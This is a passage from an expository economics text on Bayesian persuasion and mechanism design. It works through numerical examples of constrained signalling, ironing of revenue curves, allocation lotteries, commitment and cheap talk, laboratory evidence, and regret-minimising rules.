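Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, found this effect for a sender whose communication channel has limited capacity. She may need one more message than there are states, but never more messages than there are options. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Constrained Information Design*, extend the result to N states and K average constraints, where N + K messages are enough. Inequality constraints that do not bind can be left out of K. Babichenko and colleagues show that some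 problems with N states and K constraints need all N + K messages.

Doval and Skreta also explain why N messages may not be enough. The usual method applies a Lagrange multiplier to the constraint, subtracts the resulting term from the sender's payoff, and takes the concave closure. The sender needs at most N messages to reach a point on that closure, but she may then use too much or too little of what the constraint allows. In the example, the right multiplier is 4 per unit revealed. At this multiplier, certainty of either kind is worth 1 − 4 × 1/4 = 0 to the adviser, the same as silence. Full honesty violates the constraint and silence leaves it slack, so she has to mix them. The multiplier also depends on the prior, as *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes, so a sender who faces a different prior has to recalculate it.

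With average constraints, the sender can no longer always restrict herself to bare recommendations. A recommendation specifies the receiver's action but not his beliefs, which the constraint depends on. If the constraint caps how much she reveals, she can still merge two messages that lead to the same action, because merging reveals less. But if a regulator requires her to reveal some minimum amount, merging may break the rule.

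A stricter constraint, which Babichenko and colleagues call ex post, applies to every message separately. It never requires more than N messages. If every briefing to the executive had to score at most 1/8, his belief could never move more than about 0.35 from 1/2. He would never be certain, and the adviser would earn nothing. In online advertising, where a platform tells advertisers about the person who will see an advertisement, Babichenko and colleagues point out that a limit on each message protects the individual user's privacy. An average limit only stops advertisers from learning too much about groups of users.

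### Computing the best rule

Standard software can solve the full linear programme when there are few states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of options. If there are ten options and each can be one of ten types, there are ten billion states, and the sender has to choose ten probabilities for each state.

Without symmetry, there is probably no fast way to compute the sender's best value exactly. Dughmi and Xu prove that this is #P-hard when the options are independent but not identical. Their proof starts from a counting problem, which is to find the average absolute value of ±a₁ ± … ± aₙ over all 2ⁿ choices of signs, for given numbers a₁, …, aₙ. They construct persuasion problems with one safe option and n others, in which the sender and the receiver have exactly opposed interests. A fast method for computing the sender's best value in every such problem would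 also give a fast way to compute the average. The result does not rule out a fast method that produces the right recommendation in each state without computing the overall value, and Dughmi and Xu leave that question open.

The sender can still guarantee herself a share of her best value by using Gradwohl and colleagues' approximation for independent options. She first builds a subset of options one at a time, always adding the option that most increases the value of a simplified linear programme. She then turns that programme's solution into recommendations within the subset. The method requires that her best rule give the receiver at least his best prior expectation after every message. This holds if he has an alternative of known value that is at least as good as any other option on average, like the employee the manager could keep when candidates came one at a time.

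Dughmi and Xu offer another approach, which works for any distribution the sender can sample from. She draws states at random, mixes the true one in among them, solves the linear programme for this small collection, and makes the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state. Before he hears the recommendation, the receiver has no reason to think that any state in the collection is more likely than another to be the true one, so a rule that is persuasive for the collection is persuasive for him.

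With this method, the sender loses at most a small amount ε, but the receiver may gain up to ε by departing from a recommendation. The method therefore suits only receivers who ignore small gains. For example, a manager who ignored gains of up to 0.23 would have followed the recruiter's first rule in the example with three candidates. Dughmi and Xu prove that if the sender can only draw samples, any fast method that comes close to her best value must sometimes give the receiver a significant reason to depart from a recommendation.

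### When both people could do better

If one threshold is enough, the sender's best rule is also efficient, because it gives her the most she can get for some fixed receiver payoff. Without symmetry, the best persuasive rule may leave both the sender and the receiver worse off than they could be. The three-candidate example does not show this, because a single threshold of 5 would produce the recruiter's best rule there.

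Suppose a shop's customer needs product 1 with probability 0.2, product 2 with probability 0.2 and neither with probability 0.6, and only the shop knows which. Buying the right product is worth 1 to him, buying a wrong one is worth −4 and buying nothing is worth 0, so he buys only if he is at least 80 percent sure that the product is right. The shop earns 2 on product 1 and 1 on product 2.

The shop's best rule is to recommend the right product to a customer who needs one, and to recommend each product one time in twelve to a customer who needs neither. Each recommendation is then right exactly 80 percent of the time. On average, the shop earns 0.75 and the customer gets 0.

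Suppose that the shop never recommended product 2 to customers who need neither product, and recommended product 1 to 15 percent of them. If a customer always bought what the shop recommended, the shop would earn 0.78 and he would get 0.04, so both would gain. But a recommendation of product 1 would be right only 69 percent of the time, so he would refuse it. Recommendations of product 2 would always be right, but that surplus cannot offset the deficit on product 1.

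Arieli and colleagues study a general version of this problem, with one safe option and several risky ones. The receiver takes a risky option only when he is confident enough that it is the right one, and the sender prefers any risky option to the safe one. They prove that, with at least two risky options, the sender's best rule is generically inefficient for a whole region of priors, and that for any prior it becomes inefficient once the receiver demands enough confidence. They prove this by counting the options used in each state. In the shop example, the rule uses three options when the customer needs nothing and one in each of the other two states, for a total of five, but an efficient rule for two people and three states generically uses at most four.

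The best rule can be inefficient at most priors. In an example from Arieli and colleagues with two states and five options, it is efficient only if the prior probability of the second state is between 0.2 and 0.4. In that range, the receiver takes the sender's favourite option in both states. At every other prior strictly between 0 and 1, both people could do better. Arieli and colleagues cite a result by Shota Ichihashi that this problem never arises with yes-or-no decisions. It doesn't arise because the sorting rule scores every state with the same λ.

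### What information can do for several groups

In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2023) study how information policies affect a population made up of several types of people. Each policy gives every type an average level of welfare, and the paper describes the set of all combinations that policies can produce.

One of their examples is an online marketplace that advises a seller on prices. Customers value the product at 1, 2 or 3. High-type customers have these values with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and low-type customers with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Six customers in ten are low types. The marketplace can tell the seller about a customer's type but not about the customer's value. The seller then sets the most profitable price, choosing the lower one if two are equally profitable.

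| Seller's belief that the customer is a low type | Price | High type's average gain | Low type's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3/4 or more | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

If the marketplace gives the seller no information, the seller's belief is 0.6 and the price is 2. Suppose instead that it labels customers so that the seller's belief is 1/2 for 60 percent of them and 3/4 for the rest. The high types then gain 0.8 on average and the low types 0.4, so both are better off than with no information. If the labels lead to beliefs of 0 and 3/4, the high types gain 0.7 and the low types 0.6. The Pareto frontier is the straight line between these two outcomes.

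The calculation has to account for the two types getting each label at different rates. In the first policy, half of the low types get the label that leads to a price of 1, but only a quarter of the high types do. Doval and Smolin therefore multiply a type's welfare at each belief by the probability that belief assigns to the type, divided by the type's prior probability. After this adjustment, the possible outcomes form a convex hull. They can find each point on its frontier by solving an ordinary persuasion problem in which a planner maximises a weighted sum of the types' welfare. Here the planner would choose the first policy if the weight on the high types were more than twice the weight on the low types, and the second if it were less.

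Information cannot always help every type at once. In another of their examples, customers want to keep an outsider guessing about their type, and each loses the squared distance between 1/2 and the probability the outsider assigns to their being type B. Three customers in ten are type B and the rest are type A, so with no information everyone loses 0.04. A policy that moves this probability to either 0 or 1/2 would reduce type B's loss to zero but raise type A's to an average of about 0.14. Any policy that reveals information about customers' types increases the average loss across all customers, so it makes at least one type worse off.

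## Using the same construction to set prices and allocate goods

The seller in the marketplace example always charged a single price. Some sellers can earn more by choosing at random between two prices, and the construction that gave the recruiter her coin toss also gives the two prices and the probability of each. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) used a convex hull to find the most profitable way to sell an object, 38 years before Hahn and colleagues used one for hiring.

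### The revenue curve

Suppose a shop sells a product to customers who each want one unit. A customer's value, the most he would pay, is £10 with probability 0.2, £3 with probability 0.3 and £2.50 with probability 0.5. The shop knows these probabilities but can't tell the customers apart, and it has stock for only half of them.

Every price gives a point, with the probability of a sale on the horizontal axis and the average revenue per customer on the vertical axis. Together the points form the revenue curve.

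| Price | Probability of a sale | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 0.2 | £2.00 |
| £3 | 0.5 | £1.50 |
| £2.50 | 1 | £2.50 |

A price of £3 uses up the stock exactly, but its point lies well below the straight line between the other two. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula from the Pareto procedure gives α = (0.5 − 1)/(0.2 − 1) = 0.625, so the shop should charge £10 with probability 0.625 and £2.50 with probability 0.375. On average, it then sells to half of its customers and earns 0.625 × £2 + 0.375 × £2.50, or about £2.19 per customer. As with the recruiter's candidates, the shop never needs to randomise between more than two prices.

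The threshold is now a ceiling, whereas the manager's threshold was a floor. Along the line from £10 to £2.50, revenue rises with sales, so only the stock limit stops the shop from selling more. With plenty of stock, it would charge everyone £2.50 and earn £2.50 per customer. A seller without a stock limit never needs a lottery, because a single price always reaches the highest point of the curve. In Myerson's example, one buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller does best with a take-it-or-leave-it price of 50, which earns 25 on average.

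### Ironing

Economists call replacing the revenue curve with its concave closure "ironing". The name refers to the curve's slope, marginal revenue, which is what one more sale adds to revenue. In the shop, each sale to a £10 customer adds £10. Cutting the price to £3 brings in the £3 customers, who add 0.3 sales, but lowers revenue by £0.50, or £1.67 per extra sale, because the £10 customers now pay less. Cutting it again to £2.50 adds 0.5 sales and raises revenue by £1, or £2 per extra sale.

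Auction theorists call this slope a customer's virtual value, and Alaei, Fu and colleagues note that Myerson's virtual values are exactly the derivative of a revenue curve. When values vary continuously, the virtual value of a customer with value v is

```
v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)
```

where F(v) is the probability that a customer's value is below v, and f(v) is the density of values at v. The second term is the discount that customers with higher values receive when the price falls far enough to include this one.

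Going by marginal revenue alone, the shop should serve the £10 customers first, then the £2.50 customers, and leave out the £3 customers. No selling rule can do that, because a £3 customer can behave as if his value were £2.50. Let Q(v) be the chance that a customer with value v gets the product, and U(v) his expected gain after paying. If neither type gains by imitating the other, then

```
U(3)   ≥ U(2.5) + 0.5 × Q(2.5)
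U(2.5) ≥ U(3)   − 0.5 × Q(3)
```

The first line holds because a £3 customer who imitates a £2.50 customer gets the same deal, and the product is worth £0.50 more to him whenever he receives it. The second line follows in the same way from a £2.50 customer imitating a £3 customer. Adding the two gives Q(3) ≥ Q(2.5). Myerson proves in general that a customer's chance of getting the product cannot fall as his value rises.

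The shop does best by treating the £3 and £2.50 customers alike. On the concave closure, both have a marginal revenue of 0.5/0.8 = £0.625, the slope of the line between the points for prices of £10 and £2.50. Ironing replaces their separate marginal revenues of −£1.67 and £2 with this weighted average.

Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain the same step in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* with a monopolist who can sell 15 units at 70 or 30 units at 55. Between these two quantities, marginal revenue drops to 20 and then jumps to 50. Relative to 40, the losses on units 15 to 20 cancel the gains on units 20 to 30, so the ironed marginal revenue is 40 over the whole stretch. With 20 units to sell, the monopolist would earn 1,200 from a single price of 60. Putting a weight of 2/3 on the first option and 1/3 on the second also sells 20 units but earns 1,250, both on average.

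A gap between the revenue curve and its closure matters only if the seller would want to operate there. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, give an example in which the customer at rank t, from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, has a value of t⁴. The revenue curve lies below its closure wherever the seller serves more than a quarter of the customers. But revenue peaks when she serves only the top fifth, so she does not need a lottery.

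### How the shop carries out the lottery

The simplest method is to draw a separate random price for each customer. He sees the price and buys if his value is at least that high. He cannot influence the draw, so he has no reason to misrepresent his value.

The shop can also offer customers two options. One is certain delivery for £7.19, the average amount a £10 customer would pay under the random prices. The other is a 37.5 percent chance to buy at £2.50. The table gives each customer's expected gain.

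| Customer's value | Certain delivery at £7.19 | Chance to buy at £2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2.81 | £2.81 |
| £3 | −£4.19 | £0.19 |
| £2.50 | −£4.69 | £0 |

The £10 customers are indifferent between the two options, like the manager at his threshold, so a cautious shop would charge £7.10 instead of £7.19. The others choose the second option. At £7.19, revenue is the same as with random prices, since 0.2 × 7.19 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 2.50 is again about £2.19.

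With 200 customers and 100 units, the menu becomes a priority rule. The shop first serves the 40 customers who pay for guaranteed delivery, then raffles the other 60 units among the remaining 160, who each win with probability 60/160 = 0.375. The shop therefore never promises more units than it has, whereas separate price draws sell 100 units only on average.

Compared with charging £3, the shop earns £137.50 more from the 200 people, but they are £156.25 worse off. The £18.75 difference is waste, because some units go to customers who value them at £2.50 while others who value them at £3 go without. These two groups would want to trade afterwards, and a £10 customer who expected to buy for less from a raffle winner would not pay the shop £7.19. Bulow and Roberts therefore rule out resale, both in auctions and in the monopolist's problem.

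### Several buyers and one item

In an auction, the other bidders limit how much the seller can sell to each one. Bulow and Roberts show that the seller's problem is essentially that of a monopolist with several markets, one for each bidder. She should give the item to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue, or keep it if no bidder's marginal revenue is positive. The winner pays the lowest value he could have announced and still won.

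In their example, bidder A's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and bidder B's anything from 10 to 30. An ordinary ascending auction earns 5 on average, since B always wins and pays A's value. A minimum bid of 15 raises this to 11.25. Selling to the bidder with the higher marginal revenue, if it is positive, earns about 12.08. The marginal revenues are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, their marginal revenues are 6 and 4, so A wins and pays 7, the lowest value at which A would still win. This rule compares the bidders by the slopes of their revenue curves, just as the recruiter used one exchange rate for every set of applicants.

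If bidders have concave revenue curves, the seller needs no lottery. *Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2013) considers two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid earns 1/3 on average. If the seller also refuses bids below 1/2, she earns 5/12 on average, although she sometimes keeps an item that a bidder would have paid for.

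With two bidders who each have one of the shop's three possible values, the seller does need to randomise. She should favour a bidder with a value of £10 over one with a lower value, but toss a coin between bidders with values of £3 and £2.50, because both have an ironed marginal revenue of £0.625. At least one bidder has a value of £10 with probability 0.36, so she earns 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 0.625 = £4 on average. She could earn at most £3.45 by always selling to the bidder with the higher value, and £3.60 by setting a fixed price of £10. A £10 bidder facing a lower-value rival pays £6.25, because he could have claimed a lower value and got the item for £2.50 half the time.

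The shop's best lottery gives £2.19 per customer, or £4.38 for two. The auction gives less because both bidders sometimes value the item at £10 and only one of them can win.

All of this relies on revenue being a weighted sum of the bidders' chances of winning. *Reduced Forms* (2026) points out that this linearity makes Myerson's problem tractable, and that much less is known about other objectives.

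### What carries over from persuasion

| | Recommending a candidate | Pricing a product |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The recruiter's | The customer's |
| Designer's tool | What the manager learns | Prices and chances of delivery |
| A point on the plot | A candidate | A price |
| Horizontal axis | Value to the manager | Probability of a sale |
| Vertical axis | Value to the recruiter | Revenue |
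| Threshold | At least 9 | At most 0.5 |
| Condition for going along | No other file looks better (obedience) | Buying beats leaving (participation), and no other offer looks better |

The two problems use the same hull and the same formula for α, but the recruiter must hide the result of her coin flip, because a manager who knew that the file held candidate 3 would refuse it. The shop can show customers the price it has drawn. If it draws £10, some customers will walk away, but the point for £10 already counts them as lost sales. A candidate's point shows only what happens if the manager hires that person, so the recruiter must separately check that he would do so.

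Payments can also achieve more in persuasion than in pricing. Dughmi and colleagues observe that a sender can make any signalling rule persuasive by promising the receiver enough money for following it. In the pricing problem, no set of payments would let the shop sell to its £2.50 customers and turn away its £3 customers.

### Persuasion over identical options as an auction

Dughmi and Xu's auction method treats each file as a bidder and a recommendation as the award of the item. In their example with two stocks, a moderate stock wins with probability 5/6 under the adviser's best rule. It always wins if the other stock is not moderate, which has probability 2/3, and wins half the time if the other is also moderate. A low or high stock wins with probability 1/3.

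These three numbers are enough to check whether the investor will comply. Multiplying each by the type's probability of 1/3 gives the chance that a particular stock has that type and wins, which is 5/18 for moderate and 1/9 each for low and high. The rest of each type's probability is the chance that the stock has that type and loses. After a recommendation, the investor therefore values the winner at 1 + 5ε/9 and the loser at 1 + ε/9.

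A real auction and the adviser's problem each have a constraint that the other lacks. The adviser can favour a moderate stock over a high one because stocks don't report their own types, whereas a bidder with a high value could pretend to have a lower one. An auctioneer can keep the item, but the adviser has to recommend something, so each of n options must be recommended with probability exactly 1/n.

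The most important difference between auctions and stock recommendations is that an auctioneer can check a bidder's incentives from that bidder's own chances of winning and payments. An investor compares the recommended stock with the others, so the adviser must also know what a recommendation reveals about the others. If the stocks are identical and the rule is symmetric, the chance that a stock of each type is recommended determines this. With three or more stocks that differ, these chances may not be enough, because they show how often a stock of each type is passed over but not which stock is recommended instead. The analogy with auctions therefore depends on symmetry, as Dughmi and Xu stress.

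In a symmetric persuasion problem, the common slope of Gradwohl and colleagues also works when the options' values are correlated. In an auction, correlation can let the seller capture the item's full value. Myerson's example has two bidders, each with a value of 10 or 100, and each thinks the other has the same value as his own with probability 2/3. The seller requires anyone who claims a value of 10 to accept a side bet, in which he pays 30 if his rival's value is 100 and receives 15 if it is 10. A bidder whose value really is 10 breaks even on this bet on average. A bidder with a value of 100 who claims 10 loses 15 on average, which cancels his average gain from getting the item cheaply. The seller earns 70 on average, which is the item's average value to whoever values it more.

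### A seller who also controls information

Sometimes the seller knows more than the buyers about what the item is worth to them, as a platform may when it sells advertising space. She can then combine the two tools. Suppose Hartline's two bidders learn their values only if the seller tells them. If she tells them, she earns at most 5/12. If she tells them nothing, each bids the average value, 1/2, and she earns 1/2.

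Bergemann and colleagues solve this problem with a second concave closure. They rank the buyers by value and fix the rule that gives higher-ranked buyers better goods or better chances of winning. For each rank, they measure how much more quality the buyers above it get than a buyer at that rank. Where the resulting curve lies below its concave closure, the seller should tell buyers in that range only that their values fall within it.

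With two bidders, the curve is (1 − t)²/2, which lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so the seller should reveal nothing. With more bidders, she should reveal values up to a cutoff and conceal the differences above it. The cutoff rises with the number of bidders, keeping the average number above it at about two. Concealing the differences between these bidders makes them compete on equal terms. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a seller who can also design the selling rule should always conceal some differences between buyers.

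### Allocation without money

Some planners can't charge for what they allocate. A lottery is then useful for a different reason, because it shows how strongly people care.

Suppose a laboratory has one microscope, free on Monday and Friday, and two researchers, Ana and Ben, who could each use it on either day or both. Ana values Monday at 6 and Friday at 5, while Ben values Monday at 9 and Friday at 3. Both will tell the director they prefer Monday, and if she asks how much they want it, both have reason to exaggerate.

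Miralles (2012) found the rule that maximises the sum of people's values in problems like this, under certain conditions on how the values are distributed. Arieli and colleagues describe how it works for two people. If they want different things, each gets their favourite. If they want the same thing, each starts with a 50% chance of getting it, and they bid part of that chance for the other thing. The winner gives the loser the part they bid.

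If Ana bids 0.3 for Friday and Ben bids 0.15, Ana gets Friday and keeps a 0.2 chance of Monday, while Ben's chance of Monday rises to 0.8. This is worth 0.2 × 6 + 5 = 6.2 to her and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 to him. A coin toss for Monday, with Friday going to the loser, would be worth 5.5 to her and 6 to him. By giving up some of her chance of Monday, Ana has shown that she cares less than Ben about the difference between the days.

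Arieli and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which randomising relaxes incentive constraints in this way, and others that identify conditions under which a rule without lotteries does just as well. They show that, under Miralles's conditions and with two or more people, the best rule that gives people a reason to be honest is always inefficient. Some other way of allocating the days would make one person better off on average without harming anyone else, if people reported honestly under it.

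The proof uses the common weights from the earlier section on varying sets of options. An efficient rule can randomise over who gets Monday only when Ana's value for it times her weight equals Ben's value times his. The weights are fixed, but the values differ from week to week, so the two products are almost never equal.

Suppose that in half of the weeks Ben is less busy, and his values are 6 and 2 instead of 9 and 3. He ranks every lottery the same way, because both values are a third lower, so he makes the same bid and still gets Monday with probability 0.8. A director who knew which weeks were busy could give him Monday for certain in those weeks and with probability 0.6 in the others. Ana would still get Monday one week in five on average, so she would lose nothing. Ben would gain 1.8 in a busy week and lose 1.2 in a quiet one, an average gain of 0.3. The director can't use this rule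 because Ben would say that every week was busy.

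## Checking the lottery against weak commitment and wrong estimates

The coin toss between candidates 3 and 5 gives the recruiter 9 if she follows the coin's result, she knows the manager's values exactly, and the manager maximises expected value and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. If one of these assumptions fails, she can lose as little as a tenth of a point or as much as everything she gains by giving advice.

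### When the recruiter can ignore the coin

If the coin picks candidate 5, the recruiter would gain 2 by naming candidate 3 instead. If nobody can check the coin, she will name candidate 3, and a manager who expects this will ignore her recommendation. If he then chooses without her advice, she gets 5.5.

Economists call this situation cheap talk. The sender has made no commitment and can send any message without penalty, and the receiver cannot verify it. Kamenica and Lin (2024) prove in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, apart from exact coincidences in the values, commitment helps the sender if and only if she would want to randomise once she had it. For example, the best investigation for the prosecutor from the first section is randomised, and with cheap talk he convicts nobody because he would call every defendant guilty.

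For one half of the proof, suppose the best rule uses no lottery. Apart from coincidences, the receiver then strictly prefers to follow each message. If in some state the sender would prefer a different option that she recommends in other states, she could recommend it there with a small probability, and the receiver would still comply. That would improve on the best rule, which is impossible. The sender therefore never wants to lie, so she gains nothing by promising to follow the rule.

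Commitment usually has some value when there are many options. If we draw both people's values at random and there are many states, commitment is worthless in about 1/4 of problems with two options, 1/27 with three, and one in 17 million with eight.

The recruiter's own problem is an exception, because interchangeable files create exact ties. She can name two files, those of candidates 3 and 5, and let the manager toss the coin. Every file, named or not, is worth 9 to him on average, so he is willing to choose between the two at random. She cannot gain by naming a different pair, since no pair averages more than 9 for her. This gives her the full 9 without any commitment, but only because the odds are even and candidate 1 is worth no more to her than candidate 5. If candidate 1 were worth 8.1 to her, she would name candidates 1 and 3, and the manager would ignore her.

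### Substitutes for a binding promise

A weaker requirement than full commitment is that the rule never makes the sender send a message that leaves her worse off than silence. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) that a receiver finds such a rule easier to trust. In their example, a credit agency advises a lender about borrowers, half of whom will repay. The lender refuses a loan if the probability of repayment is below 0.3, makes a huge loan if repayment is certain, and otherwise makes a small one. The agency earns 10 from a huge loan, 1 from a small loan and nothing from a refusal.

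The agency's best rule is to tell the truth, which earns it 5 on average. But whenever it reports a bad borrower, it loses the small loan it would have secured by saying nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore rule out any message that leads to a refusal. The agency can then vouch for four in seven good borrowers and send one message about everyone else, whose probability of repayment is exactly 0.3. This earns it 25/7 on average, about 3.57.

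On the belief plot, the constraint removes the beliefs at which the receiver takes an action the sender likes less than the receiver's default action, and the sender takes the convex hull of the remaining points. In the linear programme, the constraint only fixes some probabilities at zero. Zhang and colleagues also find problems in which the constraint does not lower the sender's payoff, including bilateral trade and first-price auctions with a reserve price.

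The recruiter's coin toss already meets this requirement if we count the manager's blind pick as worth 5.5 to the recruiter, because naming candidate 5 gives her 8. She is still tempted to name candidate 3. The constraint compares her message only with silence, not with a lie that would benefit her more, so it makes her promise easier to keep but doesn't enforce it.

Repeated use lets the manager check whether the recruiter cheats, but he needs a record of whom he hired. Knowing how often she names each position would not help, since she names every position equally often whether she cheats or not. The receiver can verify these message frequencies in credible persuasion, a model by Lin and Liu with which Zhang and colleagues compare their own.

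With such a record, small cheating takes longer to detect than large cheating. A recruiter who always named candidate 3 would be detected within about ten posts. One who named candidate 3 in 55 percent of cases would gain 0.1 points per post. Her excess over one half would reach two standard errors only after 400 posts, when she would already have gained 40 points.

A sender who gathers her own evidence may also repeat a test until she likes the result. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs his best investigation twice and shows the judge a "guilty" result if he gets one. Each run flags 3/7 of innocent defendants, so two runs flag 33/49 of them at least once. The probability of guilt after a "guilty" result is then 0.39, and a judge who knew about the second run would acquit.

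The damage can also be repaired if the judge knows that the prosecutor runs every test twice. A test that flags only 24 percent of innocent defendants then has the same effect as the original test run once. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that a sender who repeats an experiment and discloses only the best outcome can reach the full-commitment result, because the receiver takes this selection into account. Disclosing nothing must lead to the action the sender likes least, because otherwise the sender would sometimes prefer to stay silent.

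To allow for hidden experiments, the receiver needs to know how many there might be. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who commits publicly to one experiment and may then run more in private. The sender cannot get her commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about the number of extra experiments and she could gain by disclosing selectively after her best public experiment.

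*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) models persuasion over time, where sharing information takes effort from both sender and receiver, and neither can commit to future actions. In one equilibrium, the receiver can refuse to listen because he expects the sender to stop early. When the effort required is small enough, other equilibria range from close to the sender's optimum to close to full disclosure.

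### Persuasion in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied the strength of commitment directly. In the design described in their 2019 working paper, an urn held two blue balls and one red, and the computer drew one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced how often she would say "red", "blue" or nothing for each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise her rule. The message came from the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, which both players knew, and otherwise it came from the revised rule.

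The experiment had 384 students from New York University in 24 sessions. Each played 25 paid rounds in a fixed role, with a new partner every round, and the analysis uses the last ten. In half of the treatments the sender could lie about the colour, and in the other half she could only withhold it.

With full commitment, theory predicts that the sender says "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. The receiver then guesses red two-thirds of the time. Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a sender is by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make from her messages.

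| Chance that the announced rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Sender can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Both rows of observations change in the predicted direction. Senders also understood the temptation to cheat. With 80 percent commitment and the freedom to lie, their announced rules scored 0.43 and their secret revisions scored 0.02. Receivers paid more attention to the announcement when it was more binding. When the announced rule made red the more likely colour after the message "red", receivers guessed red about 40 percentage points more often under full commitment than under 20 percent commitment.

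The sizes of the effects are further from the theory. In the treatment with 80 percent commitment and the freedom to lie, 46 percent of the senders' strategies were close to the prediction. In another 30 percent, the sender said "red" whatever the ball's colour, in both the announcement and the revision. Fréchette and colleagues call these senders commitment-blind, because they announced the rule that would suit a sender who cannot commit. The same mistake makes senders too honest when they can withhold the colour but not lie about it, since a sender without commitment would then reveal everything. This explains why the two full-commitment treatments differ so much when theory predicts no difference.

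Senders may choose better when the task is simpler. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, let senders choose from six ready-made rules over 16 paid rounds. In the pilot sessions, receivers behaved as predicted, but senders did not settle on the rule that paid best. Fréchette and colleagues report that in Nguyen's eventual results, a large fraction of senders chose optimally given how receivers behaved. The recruiter will probably find it harder to work out the odds than to choose a rule, and a firm can work out the odds for her.

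*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes evidence from outside the laboratory as sparse and offers a test that needs no assumption about what the sender wants. A set of observed choices meets the test's two conditions if and only if some sender's optimal persuasion could have produced those choices.

### Leaving a margin

The best lottery leaves the manager indifferent between accepting the recommendation and choosing another file, so a small error in the recruiter's estimates can make him refuse. Suppose she believes candidate 5 is worth 12 to him, but the true value is 11.9. A recommendation under the fair coin is then worth 8.95 to him, while the other files average 8.99. He takes one of the other files, and her expected value falls from 9 to 5.

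She can protect herself by naming candidate 3 less often. With α = 0.45, the manager gets 9.3 and she gets 8.9, so the margin lowers her payoff by 0.1, as the slope of 1/3 implies. The last column of the table shows how far all eight of her estimates could be wrong at once, each in the worst direction, before the manager had reason to refuse.

| α | Manager's value | Recruiter's value | Error she can afford in every ρ |
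|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 1 |

The laboratory results support the same conclusion. Real receivers became more willing to guess red as the evidence for it grew stronger, instead of switching from blue to red at exactly even odds. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that the sender's best rule against such receivers has an informativeness of 0.60 rather than 0.50. Under this rule, the sender reports about 63 percent of the blue balls honestly, so the message "red" is right 57 percent of the time.

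The right margin depends on what the recruiter is insuring against. Suppose one manager in ten has an offer from an agency, and she gets nothing if he accepts it. If the offer is worth 10 to him, she should match it for every manager, which gives her 8.67 each time. The fair coin would give her 9 from nine managers in ten and nothing from the tenth, an average of 8.1. If the offer is worth 14, matching it would leave her only 6, so she should keep the fair coin and lose the tenth manager.

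### When the receiver's standard is unknown

That calculation requires the probability of facing each manager. A sender who doesn't know these probabilities can choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what she would have got had she known the receiver's values and what she actually gets. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* applies this approach to receivers who either accept or reject.

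Suppose the prosecutor does not know the judge's standard t, the probability of guilt she requires to convict. If t is at least 0.3, the best investigation for that standard convicts 0.3/t of defendants. Full honesty convicts 30 percent whatever her standard, so his regret, the shortfall from that best rate, is almost 0.7 when her standard is just over 0.3. The investigation designed for a standard of 0.5 has a slightly lower worst-case regret of 0.6, which occurs when her standard is just above 0.5 and she never convicts.

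To keep his regret down to r, he needs the judge's belief to reach each standard t with probability at least 0.3/t − r. Bayes' rule limits how many standards he can satisfy, because these probabilities, plotted against t from 0 to 1, must enclose an area of 0.3, the average belief. The smallest acceptable curve encloses

```
0.3 × ln(1/r)
```

so r cannot be lower than 1/e, or about 0.37. A rule that achieves this clears 37 percent of defendants outright. It gives the rest a score that corresponds to a probability of guilt somewhere between 0.30 and 0.82, with more defendants at the lower scores.

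The paper proves that the sender can keep her regret to 1/e for any number of states, provided she knows how the receiver ranks them. Without that ranking, her regret can come close to 1, the worst possible. The best rule often needs infinitely many messages, as the scoring rule here does. Regret has a weakness as a measure, since a rule that keeps it low can still do worse than honesty. A judge who requires more than 82 percent certainty never convicts under the scoring rule, but would convict 30 percent of defendants if the reports were honest. The paper confirms that no rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of what a fully informed sender would get.

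A sender who meets the same receiver often can learn his threshold instead. The recruiter could offer a lottery worth 12.5 to a manager whose agency offer lies between 9 and 16, then lower the value of the next one if he follows the recommendation and raise it if he doesn't. Each post halves the range, so after ten posts she knows his threshold to within 0.007. She then adds a small margin for the remaining error.

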